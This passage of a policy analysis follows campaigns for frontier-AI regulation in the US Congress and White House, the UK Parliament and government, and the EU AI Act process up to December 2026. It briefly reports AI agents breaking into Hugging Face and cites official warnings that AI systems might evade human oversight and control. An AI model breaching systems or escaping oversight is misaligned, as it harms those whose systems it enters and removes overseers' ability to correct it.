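Opponents had begun campaigning before they saw the text. In May, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, sent a letter urging a Massachusetts lawmaker to resist preemption. Roll Call (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, began advertising in Massachusetts, Trahan's state, the week the draft came out. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze, and two days later more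 than 130 groups asked congressional leaders to reject the whole draft.

The groups' letter, published as Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), argues that developing a model could not be kept separate from using it. If a state says that a model must not help anyone build a bioweapon, the company has to train the model to refuse, and training is development. Companies could therefore challenge almost any state rule on how AI behaves. The groups also expected the threat of long lawsuits to deter attorneys general with small budgets, even in cases the states would win. They asked for a federal "floor", a minimum that states could exceed, and objected to a "ceiling", a limit on how strict state rules could be.

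The signatories included large unions such as the Service Employees International Union and AFSCME, consumer groups, child-safety charities, musicians, environmentalists and a few organisations that work on catastrophic risk. Some in industry also objected to the bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes NetChoice, a technology trade association, complaining that the audits would endanger trade secrets. It also quotes the conservative Republican Chip Roy, who called preemption a "non-starter".

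In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the catastrophic-risk part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its preemption clause was much narrower than the draft's. It would block new state obligations on developers only for transparency about catastrophic risk, external auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect children, enforce consumer law and regulate how businesses use AI.

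This is the best evidence that an outside group changed a bill in Congress. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft because its preemption clause reached too far, and endorsed the bill after the sponsors narrowed that clause. Lori Trahan's office says in its *ICYMI* that the sponsors rewrote the bill in response to the group's criticism. A politician has reasons to flatter a new supporter, and the state lawmakers and the 130 groups had attacked the same clause, so Public Knowledge can't take sole credit. Still, the order of events and the account from Trahan's office both suggest that the group's criticism contributed to the change.

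The narrower ban was a concession, but it has no end date, whereas the draft's freeze would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also points out that the ban would apply immediately, although the system of private auditors would take years to build. Groups that work mainly on catastrophic risk were more favourable. In *What They’re Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, Encode's Nathan Calvin called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft.

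Trahan moved further on 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers of the next Congress. Her new outline would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, as the 130 groups had requested. The election probably explains the timing better than the letter does, since from January she would no longer need Republican votes to pass a bill in the House. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). He hoped instead to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January (Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026).

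A federal floor may not fully settle the matter, because somebody would have to decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one, and companies could fight over that in court too. The trade association CCIA wants one national rulebook, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) raises the question of whether a floor would leave CCIA's members with the same patchwork they have now. At a debate on 1 December, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said that the objective was a harmonised approach, not preemption "for its own sake". Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Butler suggested Congress could achieve this by matching the strongest state protections.

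### The bills that would impose duties

| Proposal | Main duty or power | Status in early December 2026 | What outside groups contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders from the Commerce Department | In House committee; Trahan is rewriting it | Comments that helped narrow preemption |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut systems down; Homeland Security can order it | In House committee | Endorsements; no public evidence of drafting |
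| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders–Casar) | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI | Announced in September; accounts differ on whether it has been introduced | Years of campaigning for a ban; no documented drafting role |
| Anthropic's draft | Testing, outside evaluation, and court orders to block a model | Private draft that the company has shown to lawmakers | None documented |

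The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, like the state laws, but it sets its higher tiers mainly by spending. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and has revenue above $50 million. This would include a well-funded start-up that a $500 million revenue test would miss. A "very large" developer has spent at least $10 billion and has revenue above $5 billion. Large developers would need an annual audit. Very large ones would also have to give a licensed private organisation continuous access so that it can judge whether their safety measures are adequate.

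The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. Fines for defying an order could reach $10 million per violation per day. ARI sees the decision to release a model as the weak point. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office defines adequate mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and ARI objects that developers would be the first to make that calculation.

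The AI Kill Switch Act applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model, because the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. If the bill does not pass by January, Lieu will be better placed to push it afterwards, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

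Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their proposed ban on 3 September. In mid-September, WLRN listed it among bills that had not been formally introduced, but a later opinion article, Kyler's *Legislation to control AI is promising*, describes it as introduced. The proposal goes further than the conditional ban in the Superintelligence Statement of 2025 because it would make the ban permanent and pause other advanced development until a new federal department had written safeguards. Prohibition campaigners can reasonably say that they got the idea discussed, but neither chamber has responded to the proposal.

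Anthropic had been working privately on an AI safety bill when Politico revealed the draft in October. The company would not say how widely it had shared the draft (Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*). The bill contains much of what campaign groups want, including outside evaluators, whistleblower protection and incident reports. It would also override some state laws on the same subjects. Only the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

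Anthropic has a particular reason to want a judge involved, since the Commerce Department shut down two of its models that June. The FRONTIER Act would let the department act first and defend itself in court later. If Congress combines the two texts, how it resolves this difference may show the company's influence.

In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune, Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were revising a 2023 bill to make companies legally responsible for reducing their models' harms. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, thinks transparency and outside audits could move quickly because large developers and safety advocates both support them. If he is right, the first federal requirements will be ones the companies have already accepted, as happened in the states.

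### Money in the 2026 midterms

Two super PAC networks dominated AI-related spending in the midterm elections. Leading the Future is pro-industry, while Public First is supported by Anthropic and its chief executive. The figures below come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
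| Total spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, in a count with two races still uncalled |
| Primary in New York's 12th district | $15 million for Alex Bores | $8 million against Bores |

Gage's totals are lower but also show the pro-industry side behind. The win rates, 59 percent for Public First and 85 percent for Leading the Future, indicate almost nothing about influence. Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal records for The Intercept, found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

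Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost his Democratic primary in June. By Bloomberg's figures, his supporters in Public First outspent Leading the Future, which attacked him, by nearly two to one, though commentators often treat the race as proof of what industry money can do. The attack may have hurt him, or he may have lost for local reasons. It also cost Leading the Future donations. After an outcry among OpenAI's employees, the company's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

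The biggest general-election bet failed more clearly. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the other Republicans the AI super PACs supported also lost, including some of Public First's candidates. A national swing to the Democrats explains these losses better than anyone's position on AI.

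Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an advocate of AI regulation in Colorado's legislature. Their arrival in Congress may matter more than the network's overall record, because few members have already taken an AI law through a legislature. Money is a less reliable way to win over a politician who has other plans. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's new governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

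Voters' opinions probably frightened legislators more than either network did. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The second finding is hard to reconcile with pre-election reports that AI ranked low among voters' concerns. However, that question combined AI with data centres, and many people who object to a data centre nearby may have no opinion about frontier safety audits.

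The industry super PAC Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash in late October, according to The Intercept's figures in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). It plans to be active in 2028 (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Even a modest number of members of Congress grateful for its support could help it block a bill.

### The White House as a closed venue

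A president can act on AI in days without holding a hearing or publishing a draft. Outsiders often don't learn what the White House was considering until it announces a decision, and then they have to guess who influenced it.

In May 2026 the conservative coalition led by Humans First sent Trump its letter on mandatory testing, asking for an executive order. The coalition argued that companies could not police themselves and that some had openly discussed selling their most capable systems to countries with different values (The Decoder). On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026) describes as creating a voluntary framework for frontier models before their release. The legal-affairs publication Lawfare reports that the government can get access to a model up to 30 days before release and that the order states it creates no licensing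 requirement.

The coalition got an order on its subject within weeks, but not its main demand, compulsory testing. Officials may have been preparing the order before the letter arrived. Without drafts or meeting records, outsiders cannot tell whether the letter affected it.

The voluntary framework soon looked less voluntary when, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The department lifted the controls around the end of the month (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). According to Lawfare's analysis, the administration now has a licensing system in practice. The government therefore has something close to the power to stop a release that campaigners wanted it to have, but there is no published standard for using it and outsiders have no role.

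In early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information, a technology news site. This makes the framework hard to campaign about, because a group that can't find out what the tests are can't show that they are too weak or that officials treat one company more gently than another.

The 29 September accord with six companies is more visible because it sets deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies must form internal safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore be in place a month before the standards exist. A company that missed a deadline would be embarrassed but not fined.

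Campaign groups that wanted outside audits can count the accord as a partial success. But Illinois had already passed its audit law, and the summer's incidents had given the White House its own reasons to act. The companies probably conceded little beyond what they already expected to concede.

### Whether access to the president's coalition mattered more

During the moratorium fight, Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Steve Bannon's show to tell viewers to call their senators. Davis says he also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral despite pressure from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz. Ordinary campaign groups don't have that kind of access. But this is Davis's own account, and Cruz says Trump called the compromise with Blackburn "a terrific agreement" the night before it collapsed, which suggests Trump was not entirely neutral.

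Who made the decision explains the different results better than public opinion does. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65 percent of Americans, and 53 percent of Republicans, said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Opinion probably changed little between July 2025, when the moratorium failed, and December, when Trump ordered much of the same policy himself. In July the conservative opponents needed only four Republican senators, whom governors, attorneys general and Bannon's audience could all pressure. In December they had to persuade Trump, who was also hearing from Sacks and the industry, and they failed.

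Conservative access therefore seems to have mattered more than general public pressure in a Republican Senate, where it could split the majority. At the White House, it got people a hearing but little control over the decision. The Senate case fits well with Kolb's finding that nuclear power protests succeeded mainly where political leaders were already divided.

Republican contacts will still be useful after January. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so even if they all agree, they will need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Democrats must also agree on who writes the bill. Some of the incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take the subject away from their committees.

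## The UK Parliament and government

Members of the UK Parliament are much easier to reach than the ministers who decide what becomes law. The prime minister normally leads the largest party in the House of Commons, and the government sets most of the Commons' timetable. Bills the government supports usually pass, and those it opposes seldom reach a vote. Campaigners against superintelligence have signed up more than a hundred politicians since late 2024, but the government has still not introduced a law on frontier AI.

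Before the campaign began, Labour's manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). When an MP asked for a timetable in January 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan answered that the government does not speculate on legislation ahead of future sessions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A new session began in May without an AI bill, and Mondaq does not expect the next King's Speech, in which the government announces its programme, until late 2027 at the earliest.

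### Why private members' bills rarely become law

Backbenchers, the MPs who hold no government post, can introduce private members' bills, which the Commons debates on a limited number of Fridays. A ballot gives a few MPs priority. Others can use the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech in favour of a new law but does not provide time to debate it later. According to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, a bill without a high place on the day's list is unlikely to progress unless everyone is expected to agree to it.

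When debating time runs out, any MP can postpone a remaining bill by shouting "Object", so the government can stop a bill without arguing against it. Parallel Parliament (2025) shows one bill after another being postponed this way on 4 July 2025, including bills on ticket sales, garden peat and lawsuits meant to silence critics.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a non-profit, runs the main campaign on superintelligence in Westminster. It wants a worldwide ban because it thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction. It had no contacts in Parliament and began by writing to members. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, dates the first briefings to September 2024 and the systematic campaign to November, while ControlAI counts its published results from December.

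García Martínez had held more than 150 of these meetings by February 2026, usually with a colleague. Of the 140 introductory meetings, 126 were with politicians and 14 with their staff only. MPs made up 42 percent of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35 percent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures most of the rest.

In a briefing, ControlAI's staff explain the risk, answer questions and ask the politician to support a public statement. Many politicians were surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users or resist being shut down. One interrupted to ask what a single member could do, and García Martínez now brings up practical next steps earlier. A politician's party made less difference to a meeting than a background in computing or an interest in problems such as climate change.

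The statement notes that Nobel laureates, scientists and heads of AI companies want the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. It contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligence, which "would compromise national and global security". It calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation, but does not call for a ban. ControlAI showed the text to some MPs and staffers, who predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

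They were wrong, though the campaign took a long time to find its first ten or so supporters. Support then grew steadily to between 40 and 50, after which supporters began introducing ControlAI to their colleagues. The total passed 100 around December 2025 and reached 125 by 5 May 2026. Growth slowed after December, from about seven new supporters a month to no more than about five, although García Martínez describes the message as spreading "faster and faster". In July, the Labour MP Alex Sobel still put the coalition at "over 125".

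ControlAI has not published what the UK campaign cost. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), says it has a small budget and a team of fewer than 15 people. About three of them worked on the UK Parliament. They spent roughly four years of staff time in total and gained 125 signatures, or about 31 per person per year. This estimate excludes managers, media work and the mailing list, whose British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails.

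### What a signature is worth

The most detailed evaluation of the campaign appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people compare ways of doing good. It is not independent, because lgonza and the co-author who wrote it belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on a draft. lgonza and the co-author disclose all this and invite criticism.

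They compared how many politicians ControlAI and eight other British campaigns signed up, how long it took, how many staff each had and what advantages each started with. They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient, and recommended giving it more money. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, is probably the closest match. It won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI signed up 125 in 16 months, or 94 a year.

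The gap between ControlAI and Zero Hour is smaller if only supporters in Westminster are counted. That includes all of Zero Hour's supporters but only 93 of ControlAI's, which lowers ControlAI's rate to about 70 a year. If its campaign began in September 2024, as García Martínez says, the rate falls to about 56. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up MPs faster than ControlAI, with 87 in about a year compared with about 46 in 16 months. However, the People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman and a cause that 61 percent of the public already supported, while ControlAI was raising a subject that many politicians had never heard of.

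All eight comparison campaigns were well known and fairly successful, so they set a demanding standard for ControlAI but cannot show how often this kind of campaign changes policy. The recommendation to donors also rests mainly on staff numbers and signatures, and it acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether the support will lead to a law.

They also warn that endorsements differ in value. An MP risks almost nothing by signing an early day motion, a formal expression of opinion that the Commons seldom debates, but backing a specific bill can harm their career. The evaluation rates ControlAI's request as "high" commitment. This seems generous, because Labour MPs who signed were asking the government to keep a promise in Labour's own manifesto. García Martínez would reply that signatures are public and that early supporters took a risk by putting their names next to the word "extinction".

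Nearly half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. At that rate, all 160 or so meetings would have produced about 78 signatures, so dozens of people probably signed by email or before their meeting started. Some may have trusted a colleague who had been briefed, and others may have signed without much thought.

Supporters' later actions are a better measure. Eleven MPs co-sponsored an amendment that ControlAI helped to draft in March 2026. Even if all eleven had signed the statement, they would be only about a quarter of the MPs who signed it.

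Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign for a climate law used MPs' signatures to get the government to act, rather than relying on backbenchers to pass the law themselves. It had 120 to 150 staff and got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed its motion. Eighteen months after the launch, the government put a climate bill in its own programme, and the bill became law in 2008.

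AI companies mostly lobby the government directly. In official disclosures covering the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza's evaluation counted at least 530 meetings across all departments between ministers and AI companies or their allies. ControlAI had about one. At the technology department, industry outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1, and Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings, against 28 for everyone outside industry. The figures suggest that ControlAI had built its support in a different part of the system from where ministers were forming policy, although meetings do not prove influence and ministers have good reasons to talk to the companies.

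### Debates and the shutdown amendment

ControlAI says its work led to two House of Lords debates in January 2026. In his question for the 8 January debate, Lord Fairfax cited a warning from the head of MI5 that autonomous AI systems might "evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026), so MI5's warning may have prompted that debate as much as ControlAI did. The campaign's influence is clearer three weeks later, when Lord Hunt urged the government to take the lead and named ControlAI as part of an emerging coalition (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He also noted that DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. A few days later, Lord Leong, answering another question on the government's behalf, said it would legislate "where necessary" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

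On 18 March Sobel and MPs from three parties proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened large-scale damage to infrastructure, national security or human life. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment could also have put the first definition of superintelligence into law.

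Amending a government bill avoids the shortage of Fridays for private members' bills, because the government has to find time for its own bills. But the government's majority can vote the amendment down. The Commons had not considered the proposal by early May. Members of the Lords later suggested similar powers, and by September the government had rejected the idea.

The March amendment came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so that incident cannot have prompted it. ControlAI's influence on the wording is well documented, but the government did not accept the amendment. Mondaq argues that a kill switch can work only if countries agree on when and how to use it, and a British minister could not switch off a model running on servers abroad. The power might still help against an attack run from a British data centre.

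### Sobel's bill

ControlAI then wrote a complete bill, with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and appealed for an MP to introduce it. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the published draft, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can defeat or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

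Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards such a system could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would also have to confiscate the model and normally order its destruction.

The draft covers much more than systems that could defeat an army. It would criminalise AI research carried out largely by AI systems, without a person approving each main stage. Companies would have to avoid significantly improving their models' ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology on their own. Large suppliers of computing power might have to record who used it and for what. The home secretary could stop risky work for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no rule, and would have to seek a global ban. Since frontier developers already use AI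 to help build their next models, the bill could restrict work they do now.

Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule on 8 September 2026. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that he told the Commons nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and called it "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The government refused to back a ban the same day. According to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), it was still exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

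Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. They asked him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The government repeated that the bill was not the right approach.

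The letter is stronger evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures, because it calls for a ban. It also shows how far ControlAI had moved the debate. In two years, the group went from having no contacts to getting former ministers to endorse its own bill, although former ministers do not control the parliamentary timetable.

The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November. The Commons sat that day, but the bill was not among the 22 private members' bills listed in UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026), 13 of which were from the Conservative MP for Christchurch. Sobel may have postponed the debate, as the MP in charge of a bill can, or there may have been another reason. MPs did not vote on the ban, so it is not known how many would have supported it.

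### Burnham's statement and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes the institute's view that today's safety techniques have "significant limitations".

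Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles for it:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

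He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked the AI Security Institute to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

None of this binds companies yet. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but they can decline it. Anthropic had recently decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the institute for pre-release testing, according to Mondaq. Agreement among the G20 will also be difficult while the United States is opposed. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

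| What campaigners asked for | The government's position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems | No bill, despite the manifesto promise |
| A ban on superintelligence in the UK | Refused |
| An emergency power to shut down data centres and AI systems | Refused |
| Use of the G20 presidency to seek a global ban | Burnham will seek an agreement on human control, but has not proposed a ban |
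| Public recognition that AI could escape human control | Given by the prime minister |

### What moved the government

The campaign can most plausibly claim to have influenced the G20 agenda. In July, Sobel called for AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency. The September letter repeated the request, and Burnham then put AI at the top of the agenda. But Britain had an obvious diplomatic interest in doing so anyway. It had set up its institute in 2023, before ControlAI's campaign, and the institute's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart. An agreement that relied on independent testing would make good use of the institute, and Burnham has already offered its expertise to other countries.

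ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office, which it reported by early May, before Burnham became prime minister. The briefing may have influenced officials who stayed on, but it is weak evidence about Burnham.

The summer's AI agent incidents made the subject more urgent, and Burnham told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly its importance had grown since July. But the government had still rejected the ban and the shutdown power after those incidents, and two newer developments fit the timing of his statement better. First, an attack that appeared to have used AI had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November exceeded those of the previous six months combined. Second, the institute had concluded that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

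The institute's advice is probably the most direct cause, since Burnham quoted its letter and asked it to publish the text. Two days earlier, he had also spoken to Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei about the pace of AI development. Campaigners may have helped by making the subject familiar to MPs and giving worried ones something to propose. García Martínez herself names harm from deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development as other reasons for politicians' growing interest. Showing that the campaign had a larger role would require a record of what officials were planning for the G20 before July and why the plan changed.

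Backbenchers have given ControlAI access, public statements and a bill, while the government has made a public statement about the danger. Burnham's promises about the G20 and the Cabinet committee also count as voluntary commitments, but to diplomacy and meetings rather than to any limit on developers. ControlAI would not regard that as enough. Miotti's September paper, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, argued that merely slowing AI development "would do nothing" about the threat of extinction. Groups that mainly want incident reports and outside checks have more reason to be pleased, since both are among Burnham's four principles, but they too would need the government to put those measures into law.

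## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models

The European Union already has a binding law on the most capable AI models, while British campaigners are still asking for one. The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but one chapter covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many tasks. Any company that offers such a model in the EU must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of models with "systemic risks" must also evaluate and secure those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

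The Act states these duties in general terms, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Outsiders have had three chances to influence the rules: while legislators wrote the Act, while experts drafted the code in 2024 and 2025, and since November 2025, when the EU began revising the Act. This section follows two demands that many groups made. They wanted independent experts to test the models, and they wanted developers to assess risks to people's rights, such as large-scale discrimination, as well as risks of catastrophe.

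### How the duties entered the Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament, which is elected, and the Council, where national governments sit, each decide what changes they want. Negotiators from all three then settle the differences in private meetings called trilogues.

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use, which left it unclear how to regulate a model with thousands of uses. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were debating this question by the summer of 2022, and that ChatGPT's release that November made it urgent. No campaign can therefore take sole credit for putting the subject on the agenda.

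In March 2023 the two MEPs leading Parliament's work on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, which would have brought strict duties. By June Parliament had settled on milder rules, which would require developers of "foundation models" to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to involve independent experts. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, complained that this was much narrower than Parliament's earlier work. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might have to leave the EU, then took it back.

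During the trilogues, companies sent national governments their proposed wording. Meta sent a 134-page table with its preferred text for dozens of articles. Google wanted duties only for the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to exempt models not yet on the market and to delete the references to independent experts. The US government suggested that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people’s rights* (2023) records that 150 organisations urged the negotiators to put people and fundamental rights first.

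Corporate Europe Observatory also counted meetings. It campaigns against corporate lobbying, but its figures come from public registers. MEPs reported 277 meetings about AI in 2023, up to mid-October, of which 185 (67 percent) were with companies and trade associations and about a tenth with civil society. Senior Commission officials reported 97, of which 84 (87 percent) were with industry and 12 (12 percent) with civil society. Industry's share was larger at the Commission, the less public body, but civil society's share was about the same at both. The counts cover every kind of AI, not only general-purpose models.

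The secrecy of the trilogues favoured insiders. In October 2023 negotiators were considering a top tier of models that independent auditors would check regularly. The press reported this on 17 October, but Microsoft had already adapted its position to the plan in a paper dated 13 October.

The companies' most useful allies were governments that hoped to build their own AI industries. France was backing the start-up Mistral, which former digital minister Cédric O had helped to found as an adviser. In Germany, the founder of the start-up Aleph Alpha met the entire government at a cabinet retreat, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of one meeting. Negotiators reached a deal in a 36-hour session in December 2023.

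Corporate Europe Observatory thinks the deal gutted most of the binding duties. That criticism is fair for outside testing, which the Act's preamble mentions only "as appropriate", alongside internal testing. But the deal kept some binding duties, although the three governments had wanted none. It kept the summary of training content despite objections from Google, Microsoft and Meta. Chatbots must also tell people they are dealing with AI, although Google and Microsoft had wanted the rules to leave out text.

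Groups won more in other parts of the Act. AlgorithmWatch, a Germany-based research and advocacy group, credited civil society with a rule that makes some users of high-risk AI assess its effect on fundamental rights, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*. It was less pleased with the law as a whole, and titled its comparison of the text with the coalition's demands *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights*.

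### A thousand participants and a separate room for developers

The Commission's new AI Office began work on the code in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). They chaired four working groups that involved nearly 1,000 stakeholders from industry, civil society and universities (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*). The experts published a draft, collected comments and wrote the next one.

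This process was formally far more open than a trilogue. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, nevertheless found that participants had unequal access, based on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, and American companies made up nearly half of those invited. The AI Office had promised to share the minutes with everyone else, but participants said it never did.

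Everyone else attended crowded online meetings where they could not unmute themselves or write comments. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Some had to apply to speak about a document they had not yet seen. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Civil-society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

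Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers, which was true by head count. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some groups praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and technical demands a barrier. Groups that could spare only one or two people for the process would have struggled even with equal access.

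The two campaign groups also questioned the consultants who helped run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. The Commission did not answer the groups' questions before they published. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), they complained in June 2025 to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, and said that the Commission had failed to respond. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission describes the code as prepared by independent experts in a "multi-stakeholder process".

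### What happened to the two demands

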